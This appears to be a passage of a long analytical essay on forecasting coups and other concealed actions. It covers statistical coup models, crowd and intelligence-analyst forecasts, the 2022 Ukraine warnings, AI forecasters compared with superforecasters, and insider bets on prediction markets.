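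When Predictive Heuristics tested the models behind its 2020 forecasts on the 18 coup attempts from 2010 to 2019, the AUC-ROC was 0.81 and the AUC-PR was 0.047. A single ranking can produce both a high AUC-ROC and a low AUC-PR. Suppose that one of 150 countries has a coup this year and the model ranked it 21st for risk. The model ranked it above 129 of the 149 countries without a coup, so the AUC-ROC is 0.87. But an official would have had to flag 21 countries to include it, so the AUC-PR is 1/21, or 0.048.

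An AUC-PR of 0.047 means about twenty false alarms for every real one, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds. This is about four times the score of a random ranking, 0.012.

The result does not seem specific to one decade or one set of predictors. The 2017 model scored 0.81 and 0.052 on the years 2007 to 2016. Beger remarks that an AUC-ROC of around 0.8 is common across conflict forecasting.

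### Separating whether from when

Beger and colleagues, whose ranking had Thailand near the top in 2014, tried to forecast when irregular changes of leader would happen as well as where. Their monthly data included 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. Only 35 percent were classic military coups, and 38 percent were mass protests. Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, is on the list because he resigned amid street protests in 2012. The model may therefore correctly forecast an event that nobody planned in secret, and failed plots don't count as events.

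Their method, split-population duration regression, comes from medical statistics, where some patients are at risk of a heart attack and others practically never will be. One equation estimates the chance that a country belongs to the group at risk, using slow-moving facts such as income. A second equation estimates how likely a change is this month in a country that does belong to it, mostly from facts that move faster:

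$$\text{monthly forecast} = P(\text{at risk}) \times P(\text{change this month, if at risk})$$

If a country has an 80 percent chance of being in the at-risk group, and countries in that group currently face a 1 percent chance of a coup each month, the forecast is 0.8 percent for one month and 4.7 percent for six months.

Much of the data on fast-changing conditions came from ICEWS, a system built for the American defense and intelligence community. Its software scans news stories and records who did what to whom. The researchers turned these records into monthly counts of protests, threats, and quarrels within the government.

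They built seven such models, each on a theme such as protest, finance or the leader's own history, and averaged their forecasts. The weights depended on how well each model had done between January 2010 and April 2012 and on how much its forecasts differed from the others'. A model of contagion from neighboring countries received 68 percent of the weight and a model of internal conflict 29 percent, which left 3 percent for the other five.

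The data were very limited for such a complex design. They included 25 changes of leader for training the models, 11 for setting the weights and 8 for the final test, which ran from May 2012 to March 2014. In that test, the public-discontent model, which had less than 1 percent of the weight, did slightly better than the contagion model, which dominated the weighted average. The combined model had an AUC-ROC of 0.84. At the cut-off that best balanced recall and precision in hindsight, it correctly predicted 2 of the 8 changes and raised 25 false alarms.

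### A watch list, with its false alarms

In 2015 the team turned this model into a working watch list for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. According to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), on average half of the irregular changes of leader in the following six months should occur in seven countries, headed by Burkina Faso and Egypt. Adding another 25 countries should raise the share to 75 percent.

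The 45 changes in 157 months come to 3.4 a year. If an official draws up a new list every six months from about 160 countries, a typical year would look like this:

| Length of list | Flags per year | Real events caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 countries | 14 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 12% |
| 32 countries | 64 | 2.6 | 61.4 | 4% |
| All 160 countries | 320 | 3.4 | 316.6 | 1% |

The first seven countries on the list are useful. The next 25 add 50 flags a year but catch less than one more event, a precision of 1.7 percent, which is not much better than picking countries at random.

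Even the 12 percent precision in the top row may be too high. The probabilities listed for the seven countries range from 3 to 5.8 percent and add up to 0.3 expected events in six months, or 0.6 a year, which implies a precision of 4 percent. Unless the next six months were going to have unusually few events, either the probabilities were too low or the claimed recall was too high.

The list also omitted Yemen, where the most important event of that winter took place. President Hadi resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. The model ranked Yemen 33rd, one place below the end of the longer list.

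Yemen had ranked third in the forecasts for mid-2014 but no longer ranked near the top, so the team looked for the reason. Since the earlier forecasts, they had added data from the 1990s, changed some of the models and replaced doubtful figures for the share of Yemenis excluded from political power. The source for those figures ended in 2010, and the earlier version had filled in the later years with a jump from zero to about 20 percent. Yemen ranked near the top only if the team undid all three changes, so its earlier rank had depended partly on how the missing years were filled in.

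### Thailand, May 2014

Thailand's army overthrew Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006. His sister Yingluck won the 2011 election, and by the end of 2013 large crowds were protesting and demanding her resignation. In December the protest leaders openly asked the army to step in. The Constitutional Court removed Yingluck on 7 May 2014, and on 22 May General Prayuth announced on television that the army had taken over.

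Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), published the same day, presents the coup as a success for the model and an answer to people who doubt that such events can be forecast. The model had ranked Thailand fourth, with a 9 percent chance of an irregular change between April and September. Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who published yearly coup forecasts from 2012 to 2015, had ranked it tenth.

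A reader pointed out that 9 percent for a change meant 91 percent against. Beger replied that these events are very rare and that 9 percent was 50 times the base rate. But he was comparing a forecast for six months with a rate for one month. The monthly rate was 45 events in about 27,000 rows, or 0.167 percent. Over six months that becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.00167)^6 \approx 1.0\%$$

so the forecast was 9 times the base rate. A later version of the paper has Thailand fifth, with 6 percent, which is 6 times the base rate. That is still useful information about Thailand, but a much smaller achievement than a fiftyfold increase would have been.

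The one coup among the paper's twenty highest-risk countries was also close to what the model predicted. Their probabilities add up to 1.2 expected events, with a 72 percent chance of at least one. No coups among the twenty would have counted slightly against the model. One coup is consistent with good calibration but can hardly establish it.

The public-discontent model showed some sign of anticipating when coups would happen. Its monthly risk estimate for Thailand rose around March 2014 and had also spiked three months before the 2006 coup. But the estimate fluctuates a good deal from month to month, and this was one of the five models that together had 3 percent of the weight. An official following the news would also have known about the protesters' public appeal to the army.

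The court had already removed the prime minister when the team delivered its report on 8 May. The paper describes this removal as another irregular change. If it was one, the forecast had come true before the coup and would have scored the same without it.

### Turkey, July 2016

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Erdogan. He reached the public through a video call to a television channel, and his government used social media to urge people to resist. By the next day soldiers were surrendering on the Bosporus Bridge. A wave of purges and arrests followed.

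In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) test whether their model would have predicted Turkey's failed coup attempt in 2016. Using only data available before 2016, the model ranked Turkey 26th among countries for the risk of any coup attempt that year and 11th for the risk of a failed one. Turkey had not stood out a year earlier.

The researchers made this forecast after the event. They withheld the 2016 data from the model but chose its predictors and methods knowing what had happened, and Beger himself lists this kind of hindsight among the reasons a test can make a model look better than it is.

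Turkey's rank of twenty-sixth in 2016 is ordinary for a model of this quality. With an AUC-ROC of 0.81, a country that has a coup attempt will on average rank below 19 percent of the countries without one, or about 30 out of 160. An official who watched the top 30 countries in 2016 would have had Turkey on her list, along with 29 false alarms, because Powell and Thyne recorded no other attempt anywhere that year. If she had watched only the top 20, she would have missed Turkey.

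For 2017, the model estimated a 10 percent chance of another coup attempt in Turkey, among the highest in the world, because a recent attempt is one of its predictors. The model included no data on the army, so its estimate did not account for the purge.

### When the base rate moves

Models trained on the past tend to lose predictive power as the world changes, although the size of the loss depends on how one measures it. Beger and colleagues tested a version of a well-known model of political instability that Jack Goldstone and colleagues had published in 2010. Its AUC-ROC fell from 0.78 in the training years to 0.72 and then 0.73 in the next two periods when they scored it by month, but barely changed when they scored it by year.

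The 2017 coup models also had mixed results. For successful coups, the random forest's AUC-ROC dropped from 0.81 in training to 0.73 in the test years, and the lasso regression's dropped from 0.80 to 0.77. For failed attempts, neither model's AUC-ROC dropped. The AUC-PR fell in every case, from nearly 0.09 to between 0.02 and 0.05, but part of the drop reflects the lower base rate in the test years.

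A model can also keep ranking risks well while getting the total number of coups badly wrong. The best example is CoupCast, which Curtis Bell developed at One Earth Future, a nonprofit organization. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, CoupCast estimated every national leader's probability of being overthrown in each month. Its makers trained a regression model on data from 1950 to 1974 to forecast 1975, then moved forward a year at a time, and combined the results with those of a random forest. The data included only about 600 coup attempts.

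CoupCast gave a 69 percent chance of at least one coup attempt in Africa in 2018. The Conversation (2018) reported that there were none in Africa or anywhere else. Events forecast at 69 percent should fail to happen about three times in ten, so one year without an attempt is weak evidence about the model's accuracy. The forecast for Africa in 2019 was lower, at 55.5 percent.

The first attempt came on 7 January 2019 in Gabon, which the model had ranked 47th in sub-Saharan Africa for coup risk, above only Seychelles and Tanzania. In The Conversation (2019), members of the forecasting team attribute the low ranking to Gabon's relative wealth and its more than 50 years without a coup attempt. They also describe clues that were not in their data. President Bongo had fallen ill abroad in October, his officials kept his condition secret, and he looked frail in his New Year's address. The African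 Union and the United Nations had urged restraint. A human analyst could have raised the risk estimate for Gabon on that evidence, but probably would not have expected a lieutenant to announce a takeover a week after the address.

That attempt failed quickly, and the team found that most African coup attempts in low-risk conditions do. This suggests that models mainly miss plots that had little chance of succeeding, which would be reassuring. The 2010 to 2019 test gives this only weak support. The AUC-ROC was slightly lower for successful coups than for failed ones (0.78 against 0.80), but the AUC-PR was higher (0.043 against 0.021). Neither difference is reliable, because the test included only ten successful coups and nine failed ones.

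The team expected African coups to keep declining, but nine succeeded from 2020 to 2023. The background to a crowd-forecasting question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025), lists two in Mali, two in Burkina Faso and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. A 55.5 percent chance of at least one attempt in a year corresponds to an average of about 0.8. If that rate had held and coups were independent of one another, the chance of nine or more attempts in four years would have been under 1 percent, and the nine don't include failed attempts.

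Nobody had a firm explanation for the earlier decline in coup attempts, so it was unclear whether it would last. Baker and colleagues note that attempts became rarer while the share that succeeded stayed fairly stable, which could reflect stronger governments, weaker motives or changes in communication. Beger and Ward suspected that phones and the internet had made it harder for a small group to persuade a country that it was already in charge, and they included both as predictors. A model that linked phone use to fewer coups would presumably have kept lowering its forecasts for the Sahel as phones spread there.

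The ranking was more accurate than the total, at least for some countries. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that the system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. It doesn't give the probabilities or say how many other countries had similar ones, so the number of false alarms is unclear.

One Earth Future gave up CoupCast in 2021, partly because its executive director had come to doubt that the forecasts could meaningfully affect policy. The project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, and Jonathan Powell now directs it from the University of Kentucky. His team planned a relaunch for spring 2025. The estimates in the original public files stop in August 2021, before six of the nine African coups.

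### Newer models

*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by graduate students at the London School of Economics, presents models built from data on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. In these models, the army's influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. Economic growth, inflation and poverty added little on their own.

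Their best case is Burkina Faso in 2022. One of the models compares a country with the ten past cases most like it, and for Burkina Faso, nine of those ten were followed by coups. This is encouraging, but like the Turkish ranking, it is a reconstruction, because the data run to two years after the event.

The example of Haiti in 2024 is less convincing. Its estimated probability was about 0.3, which the students describe as relatively low, shortly before what they class as a coup. They argue that another measure did indicate the danger, because Haiti's risk was 1.57 standard deviations above its own historical average. If such scores follow a normal curve, a country will be at least that far above its average about 6 percent of the time, so around nine of the 150 countries would be in a typical year. The model is also probably not calibrated if 30 percent counts as low, because coups occur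 in only one or two country-years out of a hundred.

The students call their work a screening tool and say that nobody can predict exactly when a coup will happen. They acknowledge that it missed the assault on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in 2023, although neither fits the usual definition of a coup, in which soldiers or state officials try to seize power.

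Later coup attempts are a harder test for any model with forecasts published in advance. Loyal troops stopped a coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 (Santolini, *Benin’s Failed Coup Attempt*, 2025). Mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace in Niger on 29 August 2026, according to PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics* (2026). Niger's army had seized power three years earlier, so a model that relies on recent coups should have ranked the country near the top. Benin was not part of the 2020 to 2023 wave, so a high ranking for it beforehand would be stronger evidence of a model's accuracy.

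### The case for ranking

Forecasters who publish these lists don't claim to know when a coup will happen. Ward and Beger are fairly confident about the order of the countries, but not about whether any one of them will have a coup attempt. On this view, it is unfair to judge a ranking by whether it predicted the month of a coup.

Beger's strongest argument for statistical models is that relying on country experts has its own drawbacks. Experts know far more about their countries than any model does, but most can point to something worrying, and an official has no common scale for comparing these concerns across many countries. A model puts 161 countries on one scale. Many experts also do poorly when they have to make specific forecasts that are scored.

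This seems right for decisions about where to direct attention, such as which embassies need a better evacuation plan or which loans an export credit agency should price more cautiously. A good ranking also gives analysts a better starting probability when they receive a report of a plot. But the reader who questioned the Thai forecast also objected that anyone who reads The Economist could draw up a respectable list of twenty unstable countries. Ward and Beger partly concede this when they say that their own list for 2017 contains no surprises. Beating a random ranking by a factor of four does not answer this objection. A fair test would compare the model's top twenty with a list that such a reader wrote on the same day.

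### The week and the plotters

News data offered the best hope of predicting when a coup would happen, rather than only ranking countries by risk. By 2015, the forecasts were close to real time. Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that they issued new forecasts every month, each between five days and two weeks after the start of the six-month period it covered.

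After large protests in Yemen in August 2014, the country rose to ninth place in the forecasts for September, the month in which Houthi rebels took the capital. It then fell back to around 30th before the president resigned in January. The model had raised its risk estimate in response to fighting and protests that were already public, and lowered it when there was less unrest in the news.

Coverage is also thinnest in many of the countries where coups are most common. Between 2001 and 2013, ICEWS recorded more than 40,000 events per million people in Israel and Lebanon but fewer than 300 in Cameroon and Madagascar. Beger and colleagues tried adjusting for each country's total but reported no success. Software can sometimes predict the day of a protest because organizers announce it to draw a crowd, whereas coup plotters have strong reasons to keep their plans secret.

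None of these models makes weekly forecasts. Spreading Thailand's 9 percent evenly over 26 weeks gives about 0.36 percent a week, or 1 chance in 280 for the week in which the army moved. Finer data would help only if the news contained a much stronger indicator. The monthly tests, which produced 25 false alarms and two hits, offer little evidence that it does.

The models have no variable for the plotters. Ward and Beger say that they cannot measure what goes on behind the walls of the Kremlin or the White House, and that their models don't reveal which events should serve as warning signs. CoupCast came closest to identifying individuals because it gave each leader a separate probability, but the leader is the person the plotters would be trying to remove.

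## Forecasting contests with people and with AI

In a forecasting contest, the organizers write questions in advance, people or computer programs give probabilities for the answers, and the organizers score those probabilities once they know the answers. Contestants can use anything they read, including clues that no coup model includes as a variable, such as a president's frail appearance in a New Year's address. If public information contains early signs of a concealed action, a crowd of attentive readers seems well placed to find them.

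### A coup somewhere in Africa

In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public contest, asked whether there would be a successful coup in Africa within six months. Between April and October, 69 people made 463 forecasts. The crowd's final probability, before soldiers overthrew the president of Madagascar, was 28 percent.

The contest's note on the outcome dates the crucial day "Sunday, 12 September 2025", a misprint for October, since 12 September was a Friday. According to Africanews' *How events unfolded in Madagascar* (2025), Colonel Michael Randrianirina declared on 12 October that his unit would oversee all the armed forces, and President Andry Rajoelina's office denounced an illegal attempt to seize power. Taha's *Madagascar protests* (2025) reported that Randrianirina announced on national radio and television two days later that the army had taken over.

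By then the danger was public. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) reports that on 11 October, three days before the takeover, the colonel's unit came out in support of young anti-government protesters. The question closed the following afternoon with the crowd forecast still at 28 percent, perhaps because many of the 69 forecasters had not updated their forecasts for weeks.

The crowd had stayed close to the historical rate. In an earlier round, on a page of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), one contestant estimated from a chart that 30 to 35 percent of half-years since 2000 had seen a successful coup, and said that forecasters don't know what plots are under way. Another fitted a simple distribution to the years 2000 to 2023 and got a 65 percent chance of at least one successful coup per year, which he thought was close to the first estimate. But if coups are independent, a 65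 percent chance over a year means a 41 percent chance over six months, not half of 65. Coups tend to cluster, which lowers the share of half-years with at least one, so the first estimate may still be right.

The answer was "yes" if any officers or officials carried out a successful coup in any of Africa's 54 countries on any day, and a leader who illegally refused to leave also counted. If the 28 percent is spread evenly over countries and weeks, the chance for Madagascar in the week its army acted works out to about 1 in 4,300. Even an answer of 100 percent would have given Rajoelina no reason to watch that colonel in particular.

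### Crowds against classified analysts

A US government research program in the early 2010s offered a rare chance to test whether intelligence analysts, who can read intercepted messages and agents' reports, forecast much better than volunteers with newspapers. The Good Judgment Project, one of the teams in the program, collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers and called the best of them superforecasters. Meanwhile, analysts traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. They bought and sold contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a probability.

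Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company Good Judgment, report that the project's best methods were 34.7 percent more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The winning method was a formula that combined the forecasts of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. A newspaper column of November 2013 made a more dramatic claim, that top amateurs beat analysts with access to intercepts by about 30 percent. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know where the columnist got his figure, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then. They also say no data compare superforecasters directly with analysts.

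Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of the gap to this formula, which works better than a market with few traders. When the volunteers traded on a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. This fairer comparison still shows no benefit from the analysts' access to secret information.

However, such a benefit could easily be missed in an average over 139 questions. Suppose secret information mattered for only 5 of them, cutting the Brier score on those from 0.25 to 0.05. The average over all 139 would improve by 0.007, too little to notice beside a typical score of about 0.19. An analyst who reads one army's messages has an advantage on questions about that army, but probably none on most others.

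A second dispute concerns ordinary intelligence reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) wrote 99 questions based on such reports and put them on the classified market. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates.

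Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the five readers were partly reporting their own opinions, which they had written down just before reading. On the same questions, the average Brier scores were:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading and updating | 0.150 |

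The readers working alone were about as accurate as the market. They did worse only when they had to guess what a report meant, so the experiment may have measured the vagueness of the reports more than the skill of the analysts who wrote them. Stastny and Lehner also found that reading the reports did not, on average, make the readers more accurate. The readers' final forecasts look better, but by then they could also use information that had come in since the reports.

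Mandel wanted the agencies to run a cleaner trial that put the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Such trials are rare. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how US agencies sponsored two crowd-forecasting platforms between 2010 and 2020 but struggled to work them into their analysis.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

The people who write warnings and act on them also have to judge how sure they are. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and similar schools in Canada and Norway. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.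 Most statements were about current facts and some were about future events. The survey collected 63,130 judgments in total.

When they said a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time (the article's introduction says 58). Statements they put at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

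The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110, and the total exceeded 100 for 244 of 280 questions. "Is this government hiding a data center?" is open to the same bias because it also presents a single statement to judge. Friedman recommends estimating the chances of several explanations together, such as that a suspicious building is a data center, an ordinary factory or a military depot.

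A randomly chosen group of officials spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but both groups still scored worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time.

The survey measured the quick intuitions of officials who had no classified reports, no colleagues to consult and little reason to work hard on their answers. Formal analysis may correct some of the bias or even reverse it. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts in which Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. The 57 percent figure also can't be applied to coup warnings, because the statements in the survey were true far more often than coups happen. A tendency to believe the statement being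 judged would probably do more damage when nearly all such statements are false.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 lets us compare, by date, the forecasts of governments with secret sources and those of a public crowd. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, traces the American and British warnings. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the public forecasting website's probabilities that Russia would invade in 2022.

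| Date | American and other Western warnings | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2021 | The CIA and MI6 send memos to Kyiv; Washington briefs NATO on a possible massive invasion | No forecast yet |
| December | Officials have a fairly clear picture of the war plan | 35% (12 December) |
| January 2022 | Details include an attack from Belarus, a landing at Hostomel airport and a plot to kill the president | 52% (18 January) |
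| 12 February | President Biden tells aides that war is inevitable and could start any day | 65% |
| 18–19 February | A Western official briefs Ukraine's military intelligence chief for three hours on the Hostomel plan | 75% (19 February) |
| 22 February | US officials show Ukraine's foreign minister where Russian tanks are waiting | 89% |

The governments were clearly ahead of the crowd. In November 2021, according to Stars and Stripes' *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion* (2022), American officials were already showing allies maps of where Russia would place its forces. Metaculus did not open *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) until 11 December. The crowd scored −6.1 on Metaculus's scale, where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores zero, because its forecast was below 50 percent for the first weeks.

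The crowd also had secret information that the US government had made public, so its probability depended partly on how far it trusted that government. The background to a similar question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), began with a US intelligence report that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops. Biden had ordered his staff to declassify as much as they safely could, and a European official recalled reading the contents of secret briefings in the *New York Times* a few hours later. Shortly before the invasion, Dempsey, of Metaculus, listed the signals that forecasters were watching, which included satellite pictures, troop movements and Biden's statement that he was convinced Russia had decided to attack.

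Many professionals did not trust the warnings of an invasion. The French and German services knew about the same troops but thought the buildup was a bluff, partly because they expected an invasion to fail and remembered the false American case for war in Iraq. In January, a few days after the Metaculus crowd put the chance of an invasion above 50 percent, Ukraine's President Zelenskiy told his people not to stock up on food and matches. The volunteers, who didn't have to manage an alliance or prevent a panic, judged the public evidence better than several governments did.

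But the crowd's question covered the whole of 2022, so its 52 percent forecast in January gave no indication of which month Kyiv should prepare for. American officials named the actor and the act in November and narrowed the window to days in February. Their warnings meet the definition of specific warning, so secrecy does not make specific warning impossible.

But the invasion was unusually hard to hide. The Intercept (2022) reports that Russia did little to conceal its deployments, and that each order Putin issued had to reach more officials, who had to notify others. Much of the best evidence apparently came from satellite images and intercepted communications, some probably from the directorate that drafts the Russian army's plans. Putin did hide his intentions well, even from his foreign minister, according to two Russian sources. In December the Americans had seen the plan but had no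 solid evidence that he had decided to carry it out. A coup plotted by fifty officers would be easier to hide, because it would need no field hospitals or tank columns.

In April 2021, during an earlier buildup, American intelligence suggested that Putin would use a speech to make the case for military action. Biden called him and proposed a summit. The speech was mild, and the Russian army announced the end of its exercises the next day. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the call may have delayed an attack.

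### A company that says its AI foresaw the invasion

Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for an unnamed US government client. The company made the prediction four months in advance, with 80 percent certainty. Rhombus says its system draws on more than 5,000 public data streams, including news and satellite images.

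In late October 2021, four months before the invasion, Russia's second buildup was already hard to miss and the CIA and MI6 were writing to Kyiv. The forecast would still be impressive if the system used only public data, since many European governments were unconvinced until February. But the claim became public two years after the event, without the company's other forecasts, so nobody outside the company can count how often the system gave an 80 percent chance to an attack that never came.

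A program that raised the alarm at every Russian buildup would also have predicted this invasion, but it would have given a false alarm in the spring of 2021 and perhaps during many earlier exercises. To judge whether a system can tell real threats from false ones, an evaluator would need all of its high-probability forecasts, with dates, especially those from quiet periods. Rhombus also says that it alerts customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, which happen often enough for an evaluator to score the forecasts properly.

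The company's other reported success was in detection. In a 2019 project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, its analysis of internet data found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts working alone. That suggests a large gain in recall, but "suspicious" covers people who may have done nothing wrong. One can't calculate the precision without knowing how many of the extra names investigators confirmed.

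### How AI forecasters work

Most AI forecasters today are programs built around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One of the best, from the company Cassi AI, first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It retrieves articles and filters out old or irrelevant ones. Several models then make forecasts from this material, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

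AI forecasters depend heavily on search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, cites a live test in which one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without it. But search finds only published information. If plotters keep their plans secret, the forecaster has to rely on the base rate and general signs of trouble, much as the human crowd did for Africa.

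Developers of AI forecasting systems run the same question several times, often with different models, because single answers vary. Suppose five runs give probabilities of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40 percent. The median is 5 percent, which is a sensible forecast if the outlier comes from a misread date or an invented fact, as often happens. But if the fifth run found an obscure report about restless officers that the others missed, taking the median discards that clue. Some systems pass such disagreements to another model for further research, which gives them a better chance of keeping the clue.

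Many systems then adjust the result by a method called Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the raw probability, $p'$ is the adjusted one, and the builder chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past questions. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a forecast of 80 percent becomes 89 percent and one of 10 percent becomes 3.6 percent. On yes-or-no Metaculus questions, this kind of adjustment improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016. But the fit depends on the questions in the sample, so a correction learned from elections and share prices may not suit coups.

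Some habits that are prudent in contests make forecasts of rare events worse. In a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, 38 percent of the winning bot makers limited how high or low their bots' probabilities could go, because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. But a floor of 2 percent would overstate the average country's risk of a coup attempt in a given week about a hundredfold and give nearly every country the same forecast.

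### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best models beat the crowd but still trailed a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a contest called ForecastBench. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model in the contest had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

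By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

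In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. The human scores date from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing the superforecasters with newer systems becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

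Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In August 2026, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested with the market prices they received. It found that 442 did worse than the price and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. A good price is a sensible starting point for forecasting an election, but copying is a serious limitation for concealed actions because nobody trades on most secret projects.

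The results from Metaculus are less favorable to AI, but also older. Its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by margins that grew to about 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. In May 2026, Metaculus still ranked the professionals ahead of individual bots. In its Spring 2026 Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

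The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people, and they can answer thousands of questions a day. An agency could use one to keep a risk estimate for every country up to date, which would be too much work for a team of superforecasters.

### How few questions test hidden events

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, describes an automated system that draws questions from nine sources. Five are data series on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict, and four are markets or forecasting websites, including the RAND contest. The questions can therefore be about coups, but also about unrelated subjects such as sport. Good Judgment quotes the example of whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

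ForecastBench reports results for data questions and for market questions, but it has no category for events that somebody was trying to hide, and neither do the published Metaculus comparisons. As a result, there is no count of these questions and no separate score for them. The conflict data come closest, but the number of violent events in a country next month depends mostly on fighting that is already public.

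Overall contest scores can't show how well an AI forecasts coups, because rare events contribute so little to them. Always answering "no" about coup attempts in the 2010s would have earned a Brier score of 0.0120. Perfect forecasts would have scored 0, an improvement smaller than the 0.02 gap between the best AI and the superforecasters in October 2025. An AI could therefore match the superforecasters on the whole contest without being able to foresee a single coup. At the rate of the 2010s, a test with 20 coup attempts would take about 1,700 forecasts, each covering one country for one year, or eleven years of forecasts for all 150 countries.

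An earlier contest suggests where statistical models forecast poorly. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues combined such models with the judgments of 1,085 people on 398 questions. Their colleagues included Beger and Ward, who built the coup models. The combination was more accurate than people alone, mainly on questions with a long data series, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi. The models for other kinds of questions, including some that used the ICEWS news data or dealt with leaders' resignations, covered very few questions or performed poorly.

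Those were older statistical models, and a modern language model can read a news story about a quarrel in the army that they would have missed. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* makes a more lasting point, that machines do badly where there is no past data or the context has changed. There has never been an AI-enabled coup, so no contest can measure how well forecasters predict one.

### Insider bets as leaks

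A prediction market can beat every honest forecaster on a concealed action if somebody who knows the secret places a bet. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, news outlets reported suspiciously well-timed bets on his fall. If the bettor knew about the operation, the bet leaked that information through the market price, and the price's accuracy would not be evidence of the other traders' skill.

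A lucky gambler leaves the same trace, and reporters look for suspicious bets after an event. To use such bets as warnings, an analyst would have to know how often similar ones are followed by nothing. Suppose that a large bet from a new account appears before half of all secret operations against a leader, and in 5 percent of the weeks when none is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so if the chance of an operation in a given week is 1 in 500, the bet raises it to only 2 percent.

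A better-informed observer could make more use of the bet. If the exchange can trace the account to somebody in the defense ministry, the likelihood ratio may be in the hundreds, and the authorities may have time to act. The public can't see who placed the bet. A contract on whether a leader will be out of office by the end of the month also identifies the target and a deadline, but it doesn't show whether he would resign or be removed by foreign commandos or his own generals.

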